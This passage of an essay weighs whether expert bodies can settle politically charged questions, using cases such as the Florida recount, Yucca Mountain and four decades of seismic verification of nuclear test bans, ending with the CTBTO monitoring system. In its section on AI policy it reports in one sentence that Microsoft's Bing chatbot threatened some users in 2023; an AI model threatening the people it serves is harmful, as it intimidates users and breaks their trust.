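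Researchers also recommend conflicting designs. In the literature that Jensen-Ryan reviews, some writers favour formal organizations with established networks, while others prefer temporary groups that form around a problem. Some think government funding adds credibility, while others want foundations or industry to pay. Clark and colleagues suggest why this advice might differ. They studied farming and forestry research in the tropics, because most earlier evidence came from single cases in a few rich countries, and found that the best arrangement depended on how people would use the knowledge. A farmer or minister making a single decision needs advice that fits it. Parties to a negotiation may each bring their own experts and use the findings against one another, so they need a report they can all use and a say in how the research is run.

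## The case that politics outweighs design

Sceptics question the assumption, made in advice on how to build expert bodies, that good design can protect a body's findings. They think experts keep their authority while their findings threaten nobody powerful and lose it once enough money or power is at stake, whoever sits on the governing board. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had taken care to serve both parties, fits that view.

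### Facts for each side

Sarewitz (2004) begins *How science makes environmental controversies worse* with a question that looks purely factual: who won Florida in the 2000 US presidential election? The state certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes, but the count left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show either no choice or more than one. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot.

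Sarewitz imagines handing the disputed Florida vote count of 2000 to disinterested experts. Statisticians would model the errors of the voting machines, and psychologists would study whether confusing ballots had misled people. But the experts would first need to know whether to count the marks on the ballots or what the voters had intended, and each party would favour the method that helped its candidate. In reality, the Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election, and most people accepted the new president although nobody had established the true count.

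Sarewitz thinks environmental disputes work in much the same way, with far more to measure. Many disciplines study a problem such as climate change, and each produces sound findings about a part of it. No formula combines these findings, so anyone who describes the whole problem has to choose which ones to include, and people choose partly by what they value. Each side can therefore build a respectable case from true facts, and more research gives both sides more facts to choose from. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

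In 2004, people who doubted global warming could point out that satellites showed less warming than thermometers on the ground. Sarewitz predicted that resolving the discrepancy would settle little. Within about two years, researchers had traced most of the discrepancy to errors in the satellite and balloon records, but the political fight continued.

Careful selection of experts may not help, because their training also affects what they think is important. In 2001 two ecologists at Berkeley reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Scientists who engineered crops called the work incompetent because of flaws in its laboratory methods. A researcher who studied how genes spread in the wild acknowledged the flaws but thought half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz concludes that a scientist's discipline can act as a conflict of interest that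 nobody can remove. The people appointing an AI panel could exclude anyone who owns shares in an AI company, but they would still have to choose between security researchers, who look for what a model could do, and economists, who measure the effects it has had.

Sarewitz's most troubling case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended on how fast water moved through the rock. For over a decade, researchers sponsored by the department estimated the rate at between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from critics and two outside review bodies, the department then dug a tunnel and sampled the rock. The water contained isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests, so some of it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the rate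 at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results, which left scientists less certain than they had been 20 years earlier. In July 2002 President Bush nevertheless signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build. Sarewitz argues that this happened because Republicans, who were sympathetic to the nuclear industry, had gained control of the decision.

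Sarewitz chose disputes that had dragged on, so his cases cannot show how often research settles a question quietly.

### Criticism without end

David Collingridge and Colin Reeve had offered a more general explanation in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986). According to Saltelli and Funtowicz's summary in *What is science's crisis really about?* (2017), Collingridge and Reeve argue that scientists' process for reaching consensus fails under political pressure. Their examples include lead in petrol and the toxicity of tobacco.

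In ordinary research, a few colleagues check a new result for mistakes. If they find none, others start to build on it, since an error would do them little harm. But if the result could close a factory, the owner has good reason to pay for many more checks. Every study has a sample, a control group or an assumption that somebody can dispute. Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that an opponent can use. A study then has an 86 percent chance of getting past three referees, but the same study has only a 5 percent chance of getting past 60 hired critics. Its defenders can answer with new studies, but critics can dispute those too, and the factory's opponents will do the same to the owner's research.

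Collingridge and Reeve called this the "over-critical" model. They also described an "under-critical" model, in which the powerful already agree on a policy and scientists too easily accept whatever supports it. The early estimates at Yucca Mountain look like an example. If the two models cover most cases, research is usually either too disputed to guide a decision or accepted because it supports one already made. In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge asked how settling a dispute over an industrial chemical really differed from setting subsidies for farmers.

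The history of lead suggests that this goes too far, and that endless criticism blocks a decision only if the law makes officials wait for scientists to agree. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner 1995) cites a 1976 case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, in which a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol. The judges accepted "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" and did not require a single decisive study. The technical debate continued for years, but the EPA did not have to win it before acting.

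### Policy presented as science

Wagner, a legal scholar, found that many courts were less accommodating. She studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, where an agency may have to choose between the one-hit and multihit dose-response curves. If the agency admits that it put health before cost in choosing the cautious curve, a judge who would have weighed them differently may send the rule back. If it instead gives a long technical explanation and says the question is on the frontier of science, judges usually defer to its expertise. Wagner wrote that the courts thereby make it "almost obligatory" for agencies to present policy as science, a practice she called the "science charade".

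She gives the example of the EPA's air-quality standard for ozone. The agency considered costs when it revised the standard but did not say so publicly, and a court later ruled that the law forbade it to consider them at all. Losing in court can also have severe consequences. In 1983 judges struck down a federal safety commission's rule on foam insulation containing formaldehyde because it relied on a single experiment. Over the next eight years the commission did not try to regulate another toxic product.

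Some of the charade is unintentional. Some agency scientists keep looking for an answer that no experiment can provide, so the agency never issues the standard. Others fill the gap with their own values without noticing. By 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that Wagner counted as necessary under laws requiring a scientific basis. They issued about three times as many standards in the same time under laws that told them to require the best available technology. Small budgets and hard cases may explain part of the shortfall, but even her opponents recognize the incentive she describes. James Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases" in *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003).

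An agency that expects a lawsuit would rather not disclose its policy choices. This is a serious problem for the Red Book's plan, which relies on agencies to disclose them.

### How much verification is enough

Arms control treaties raise a similar problem, though no judges are involved. A government that accepts limits on its weapons wants to know that its rivals comply too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed in a book on verification that total certainty is unobtainable, so how much certainty is enough is a political question.

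A monitoring network for a ban on weapons tests might detect half of all secret tests. A supporter of the treaty could say that a rival would need five tests to develop a useful weapon and would have only about a 3 percent chance of hiding all five. An opponent could say that the network misses half of all tests. Both would be right. Ford (2011), in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, describes the American verification standard as requiring timely detection of militarily significant cheating, not certainty. That standard does not resolve the disagreement, because engineers can estimate how many tests the network will miss but not how many the country can tolerate.

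In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argued that politics decides which description prevails. She found that governments agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted the treaty and believed that workable verification would not cost too much. Opponents made the technical difficulties worse to block the treaty. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. In this account, "adequate" verification means whatever a large enough coalition will accept, and the settlement is provisional. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification* (2003 edition), follows the disputes into the Clinton years and concludes that the end of the Cold War left the basic questions open.

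Her explanation risks being circular if the main evidence that governments wanted a treaty is that they signed one. It also leaves some room for technical work, since the parties must believe verification can work at a tolerable cost.

### Waiting for evidence about AI

Opponents of a rule can also prevent the evidence for it from appearing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make this argument about demands that governments wait for strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers warn companies against writing down dangers that might later come up in court. If companies disclose only when required, and governments wait for evidence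 before requiring disclosure, officials can keep saying truthfully that the evidence is thin.

Casper and colleagues compare this with the long campaign to delay tobacco rules. They still want governments to consider evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register their largest models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

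Comparing the harm from each kind of mistake supports them. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as harmful as blocking a safe one, blocking is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. Suppose a reporting rule is a hundredth as harmful as blocking a safe model, and its warnings would prevent half of the harm from a dangerous one. The rule is then worth having at any probability above about 0.2 percent. A government that demands the same level of proof for both measures will adopt the reporting rule far too late.

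Companies may object that reports will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Sarewitz would be less hopeful, because the reports would also give each side more facts to choose from.

### What would count against the view

The likeliest counter-example to the theory that politics always wins is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sarewitz discusses it himself, and argues that the problem had a single main cause, that DuPont had invented substitutes, and that diplomats were ready to act before scientists had resolved the major questions. He may be right, but a theory should be testable, and no success could count against this one if every success is taken to show only that the politics were favourable.

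A finding should count against the sceptics' view if it changed a decision even though the people in charge wanted a different answer and were free to ignore it. The FDA's partial ban on sulfites is a weak example because it met no serious opposition. An expert body's survival under a hostile government should also count, if the government could have closed the body or taken it over and the body kept publishing results the government disliked. If the body survived by keeping quiet, the sceptics can cite the case as support for their own view.

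A single clear example of either kind would refute the claim that no design ever works. Showing that design usually helps is harder, partly because successful protection leaves little evidence. If a minister considers suppressing a report but decides it would cause too much trouble, historians may never learn of it.

### The price of interference

Defenders of design can concede that a determined government will get its way and still argue that design affects how much it loses by interfering. Let G be what a government gains by suppressing a finding, K the effort this takes, q the chance that the public finds out, and B the political damage if it does. Interference is worthwhile for the government when G > K + qB. If K is 1 and B is 20, the effort and expected damage total 5 when the chance of exposure is 20 percent, and 13 when it is 60 percent. A government that stands to gain 10 would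 interfere only in the first case, while one that stands to gain 50 would interfere in both. The sceptics are right about the highest-stakes findings, but most of an expert body's work has lower stakes.

The outside reviewers of the Yucca Mountain project helped to force the test that undermined the department's estimate. The president still approved the site, but with the doubts on the public record. Without the reviewers, he could have approved it based on a reassuring number that hardly anyone had questioned.

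Several of the sceptics' own proposals also depend on design. Wagner wanted the law to require agencies to separate science from policy, and she wanted courts to check whether they had done so accurately. In *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* (2005), she contrasted scientists' use of disinterested reviewers with the law's reliance on parties with a stake in the answer. A rule about who reviews a study can spare it some of the 60 hired critics. Gallagher wanted treaty parties to make more of their verification decisions jointly. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's safety records with its competitors', which would make keeping poor records expensive. Even the Florida dispute ended because Americans broadly accepted the courts' authority, which came from institutions designed long before.

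Exposure deters a government from interfering with its scientific advisers only if someone is willing to punish the government for doing so. The EPA openly dismissed the members of two science committees in 2021. If a government's supporters approve of such a step, the penalty for being exposed is close to zero, and raising the chance of exposure achieves very little.

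## Can experts settle what is verifiable? Seismology and the test ban, 1958 to 1996

The argument over whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests lasted nearly four decades, long enough to compare the experts' early claims with what seismologists later learned. It became urgent after September 1957, when the United States set off a nuclear device called Rainier under the Nevada desert and no radioactive debris escaped. Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (kt), equal to about 1,700 tons of TNT. Other countries could detect tests in the air or at sea from debris, radio waves or sound. Distant observers could detect a contained underground test only from the shaking of the ground, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

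### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists can distinguish most earthquakes from possible nuclear tests by where they occur. They work out an event's position and depth from when its waves reach different stations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), anything deeper than 15 kilometres can safely count as an earthquake, because hardly anyone had drilled below 10 kilometres and the deepest nuclear tests had been at about 2.5. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for a test or in an implausible place for one.

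For the remaining events, the direction in which the ground first moved can help. The fastest seismic wave, the P wave, travels through the Earth as a pulse of compression, much like sound. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so its P wave should first push the ground up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which sends out a push in some directions and a pull in others. A station that records a clear pull has therefore recorded an earthquake. A push at every station doesn't prove there was an explosion, because the pulls may have gone where there are no seismometers. In small events, background noise often hides the first movement.

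A more reliable method compares two measures of an event's size. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, from P waves that vibrate about once a second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from slower waves that travel along the ground with about 20 seconds between crests. A long fault generates slow waves more efficiently than a bomb does. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that earthquakes in Nevada had an Ms about 0.8 higher than explosions with the same mb. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, with each unit representing a tenfold difference in wave size, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large. The difference was far greater for an underground test in the Aleutian Islands, which had an Ms of 3.9, whereas seismologists would expect about 6.1 for an earthquake with the same mb.

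The comparison requires surface waves large enough to measure, and it cannot distinguish a nuclear test from a large mining blast. It also came too late for the first negotiations, in which the experts relied almost entirely on first motion.

### The Geneva experts

In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations of a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower then called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took him to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

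An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had already reported that month that a network could detect Soviet tests down to one or two kilotons. The panel, which included no diplomats or political scientists, added that a ban would carry small risks for the United States and large political advantages. Opponents criticized it for making this judgment without political experts. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted weapons development, also pointed out that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

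The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Americans sent scientists with three junior observers from the State Department, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The American team was also political. According to Physics Today (1998), its membership reflected the divisions in the White House and among physicists, and it included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban.

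Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts that would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more, and both sides agreed to recommend a system based on it. That system would leave about 20 events unidentified each year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The Western experts wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The conference did not resolve this disagreement.

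### New data and the big hole

The agreed estimate lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out a series of tests in Nevada, in which two underground explosions gave usable seismic data. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. If explosions produced weaker waves than they had thought, many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of any given yield. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the network would reach its 90 percent target only at about 20 kt. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, gave Congress even more discouraging figures, which Richards and Zavales compare with later findings:

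| | Romney's figures, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude the Geneva network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion in Nevada | 19 kt | 10 kt |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could tell from a 5 kt explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

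A second group of experts met in Geneva late in 1959 to examine the new data and disagreed along national lines. The Americans wanted to average the readings from every station. The Soviet experts wanted to exclude stations about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. Including those stations made the explosions look smaller and a ban harder to verify. The Soviet experts also objected, with less reason, that the Americans had used a different seismometer from the one specified in 1958. The group's report ended with separate American, British and Soviet annexes.

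At the same meeting, Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation presented a theory about how to cheat. Latter had calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. A blast in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which generates strong waves, but in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back. Latter thought this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would pay people to invent ways around it. They eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

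In 1966 American researchers measured the decoupling effect by setting off a 0.38 kt explosion in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3 kt test. The cavity reduced low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, and tests in volcanic rock in 1985 gave the same figure. Latter had therefore overestimated the effect about fourfold, while a government panel had underestimated it, expecting decoupling to make a test look only ten times smaller in yield.

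A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85, the base-10 logarithm of 70. A 5 kt test in hard rock at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 5.0, and about 23 earthquakes a year on Soviet land were at least that large. Full decoupling would lower the magnitude to about 3.1, and monitors would have to distinguish the test from more than a thousand earthquakes a year. If Latter's factor of 300 had been right, the magnitude would have been about 2.5 and the number of earthquakes about 4,000 a year.

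A cavity large enough for full decoupling is difficult to make. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that in salt it needs a radius of about 25 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which is 43 metres for 5 kt. Dissolving that much salt would take months of pumping and leave enormous amounts of brine to hide. Decoupling is also much less effective at high frequencies. At 20 cycles per second, it reduces the seismic waves from a 1 kt explosion by a factor of only about 7. The office did not consider decoupling a credible way to hide tests above 10 kt.

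### Three inspections or eight

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests with a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. It wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, which it expected would require 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold the next month, but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not yet name a number of inspections. It offered three inspections in 1961.

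Better data then narrowed the gap. In 1962 American researchers cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the threshold from 100 a year to about 40, and expected that only 10 to 15 events would remain unidentified. By early 1963 President John Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 inspections, and Khrushchev was offering 2 or 3. Their officials also discussed automatic recording stations on Soviet territory. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

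Suppose one of 15 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random and always recognize a test site when they reach it. Three inspections would have a 20 percent chance of catching the test, and eight would have a 53 percent chance. If the Soviet Union held one secret test a year for five years, three inspections a year would have a 67 percent chance of catching at least one, and eight a year would have a 98 percent chance. Judging whether a 20 percent annual risk would deter Soviet leaders was outside seismologists' expertise.

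A compromise on the number might not have produced a treaty either. Richards and Zavales think that a comprehensive ban had too little support in Congress to win the Senate's consent, even if the Soviet government had accepted the terms. In July 1963 the three powers instead agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspections and allowed underground testing.

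### Vela Uniform

Although the negotiations failed, they led to a much larger field of seismology. In 1959 a panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner had recommended a national research programme, and the Defense Department's research agency began one called Vela Uniform. Before 1960 the US government had spent about $700,000 a year on basic seismology. The panel outlined improvements costing about $18 million a year, and the government provided about that much.

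Some of the money went to the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network of about 125 stations, most outside the United States. Until then, institutions had kept their own paper records and seldom shared them. The new stations all recorded in the same format, so researchers could compare an event's waves across continents. Their data also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

Early results were mixed for supporters of a ban. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3 kt device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. The seismic waves were larger than those from a 5 kt test in Nevada, which encouraged supporters of a treaty. But seismologists placed the explosion outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet proposals. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake.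 Seismic waves travel at different speeds in different regions, and nobody could yet correct for this.

By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor roughly what the United States had wanted to monitor in 1963. They could identify events down to magnitude 4.5 using depth, location and the ratio of surface to body waves, although they would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia to detect them all. The Geneva network of 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that, but with a method its designers did not have. Critics were right that first motion was too unreliable to support the 1958 estimate, although their own estimates proved far too pessimistic.

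Collingridge and Reeve's account of endless criticism fits the meetings of 1959 well, but the dispute over those figures did end, partly because governments paid for common instruments and partly because they kept testing. More than 1,500 underground explosions in the three decades after 1963 gave seismologists the data they had lacked, although the data were supposed to help governments stop testing.

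### How a legal test could look illegal

The next dispute concerned the size of tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kt from 1976. To check compliance, seismologists had to convert magnitude into yield. They use the formula

mb = a + b log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and b determines how fast magnitude rises with yield. Both numbers depend on the site. Richards and Zavales cite published values of a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep below Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock below Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well.

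Suppose the Soviet Union tests a weapon of exactly 150 kt at Semipalatinsk. The magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 log10(150), or about 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada values would solve 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y) and get a yield of about 470 kt, more than three times the limit, even though the test complied with it. A slightly different pair of equations, in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), would give about 420 kt.

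The same error would have affected the threshold that both sides accepted in 1960. American officials thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kt, but at Semipalatinsk it would have corresponded to 2.5 kt, so the Soviet Union had agreed to a much tighter limit than anyone realized. A hint of the problem had come that March, when Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not believe them because they had supplied no confirming details, but seismologists would now expect that result.

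In 1977 the US government began to correct for the difference in geology by subtracting a fixed amount from Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, argued that the government had chosen 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat", when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2, which corresponds to 600 to 700 kt on Evernden and Marsh's curve for Nevada. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude lowers the estimate to about 355 kt, and subtracting the 0.45 they considered correct lowers it to about 175 kt.

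Jack Evernden had helped discover the effect in the early 1970s, so he had a stake in its acceptance, but surface waves provided an independent check because the hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens them. At Semipalatinsk, yields calculated from surface waves agreed with those from P waves only if the correction was about 0.45. The remaining 25 kt above the limit corresponds to about 0.05 of a magnitude unit, which small errors in the curve or differences in the rock could explain.

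The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The next year the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150 kt limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them in the same way. If a country tests at exactly the limit, random error will put about half the estimates above it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, had also found no evidence of cheating. By then the government was moving towards a larger correction in response to the evidence, but it had not yet changed its accusation.

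### Measuring at each other's test sites

Seismologists could reduce the remaining uncertainty by recording explosions of known size near the Soviet site. In 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged this with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American scientists set up stations around Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet side detonated chemical explosives. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton blast from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at about the same time. Soviet scientists later took their instruments to Nevada for a return experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* described it as the first of its kind open to them.

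The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign seismometers near its most sensitive site, which it had resisted for decades. It also gave American researchers high-frequency recordings, the most useful kind for detecting decoupled explosions. Experts still disagreed about how well data from a few stations in Kazakhstan could represent the whole Soviet Union.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures yield without seismic waves. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The White House said that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union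 should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

The experiment also helped the seismologists by giving both governments a direct measurement to compare with seismic estimates. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used recordings of the Soviet test from four stations within 750 kilometres to estimate its yield at 118 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued earlier in 1988 that one or two such calibrations would make seismic methods about as accurate as CORRTEX, with an uncertainty of about 30 percent either way. Seismometers could also be used to look for secret tests, whereas CORRTEX works only if the host country announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it. In September 1990, after the two governments had agreed on new verification rules, the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty that the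 United States had signed 16 years earlier.

### A system before a treaty

Meanwhile, another set of experts had been working on an international monitoring system for a ban that governments were not yet negotiating in earnest. Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created it in July 1976. Most of its members were seismologists, from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They had to specify the system, which they could do without agreeing on how many missed tests would be acceptable. Their third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) was unanimous, unlike the report of 1959. By August 1991, they had held 32 formal sessions (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

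The Group tested its designs three times. In the first test, in 1984, national centres exchanged measurements their analysts had taken from seismograms, such as the arrival times and sizes of waves. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged digital recordings of the waves, so that others could repeat the analysis. *GSETT 3* (1994) sets out the plan for the third, which was to run a global system under realistic conditions. That system began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year after formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban had opened and more than a year before diplomats finished the text.

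The trials gave negotiators a working prototype to examine, whereas negotiators in 1958 had only a calculation. Seismic monitoring was more developed than the three other technologies planned for the treaty, and Ringdal (1996) credits this largely to the Group. Frode Ringdal may have been biased, since he worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory closely involved in the test-ban work, but the order of events supports him. But the Group's success did not bring about the treaty. The Group worked for almost 18 years before governments opened the negotiations, and they did so only after the Cold War had ended.

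### How small a test matters

By the late 1980s experts broadly agreed that they could monitor explosions above 10 kt even if the tester tried to hide them. Most thought that stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on large mining blasts would lower that threshold to about 5 kt, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed partly about science, such as how well high-frequency waves travel across the country, and partly about the risks Soviet leaders would take and the rules diplomats could obtain, about which seismologists had no special knowledge.

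For a complete ban, the question was whether very small tests mattered. Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor a complete ban even against extreme efforts at evasion. A later Livermore paper, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could give absolute assurance about very small explosions. Livermore would have lost much of its work under a ban, but it was right about this limit, since every network has a threshold below which it cannot reliably detect and identify an explosion. Sykes and Evernden's standard was closer to the one Ford describes, which does not require certainty.

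Another article from Livermore, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, treated the acceptable level of risk as a political and military judgment, as did the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1996 governments adopted a treaty that bans nuclear explosions of every size, including those too small for its monitoring network to detect. Gallagher would say they accepted that gap because they wanted a treaty. The gap had also become much smaller. In 1959 American officials feared missing tests of 20 kt, but by the late 1980s the hardest cases were muffled explosions of 1 or 2 kt.

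## Can a technical body leave the verdict to governments? The test-ban monitoring system

The test-ban treaty, adopted in 1996, divides the work roughly as Kantrowitz proposed for his science court. An international organization in Vienna runs the monitoring network and reports what it records to governments, which decide whether anyone has broken the ban. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) notes that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states, and that the treaty makes no provision for calculating the yield of an explosion.

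The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is formally still a preparatory commission, because the treaty has not taken effect. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO therefore runs the monitoring network provisionally, without the treaty's means of following up a suspicious signal.

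### From station to bulletin

The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, or 337 facilities, which together form the International Monitoring System. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of them. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the following figures for the stations:

| Technology | What it detects | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
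| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismometers are the main way to detect underground tests, but only radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, and they can do so only if radioactive xenon leaks out through cracks in the rock. The most useful isotope, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity in a little over five days, so only about a sixth remains after two weeks.

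Most stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time. A program there compares the strength of the ground's motion over a short period with its average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Another program lists possible events whose time and place would explain signals at several stations. Analysts then correct this automatic list, add events it missed and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov (2026) estimates in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that about 60 percent of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the analysts' new starting point.

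The centre also produces a screened bulletin, which filters out events that look natural, such as very deep ones. Screening involves judgement, but the centre applies the same general criteria to every country, much as the Red Book's committee wanted agencies to do with their rules for missing data. Governments receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletins, so a government that doubts the analysis can have its own national data centre repeat it. Many countries lack the staff or equipment for this. The CTBTO began a programme to help them in 2022, and reports that 17 states have since set up or revived a national data centre.

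### North Korea's tests

North Korea has declared six nuclear tests, the first in 2006 and the last in 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The network recorded all six, including the first, which had a yield below 1 kiloton and took place when many stations were still missing. About two weeks after that test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that matched it. The second test, in 2009, produced strong seismic signals, but the network found no xenon from it. In 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the third test.

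The CTBTO gave governments the times, places and magnitudes of the seismic events, and governments drew their own conclusions. Those conclusions were easy to draw because North Korea announced its nuclear tests and held them all at one site. The record is good evidence that the instruments work but weak evidence for leaving the verdict to governments, since nobody needed an impartial body to establish who was telling the truth.

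Technical analysis can also clear a country of suspicion. In October 2024 the network detected two small events in northern Iran. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*, research on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was key to confirming that the events were natural.

### Stations run by the countries they monitor

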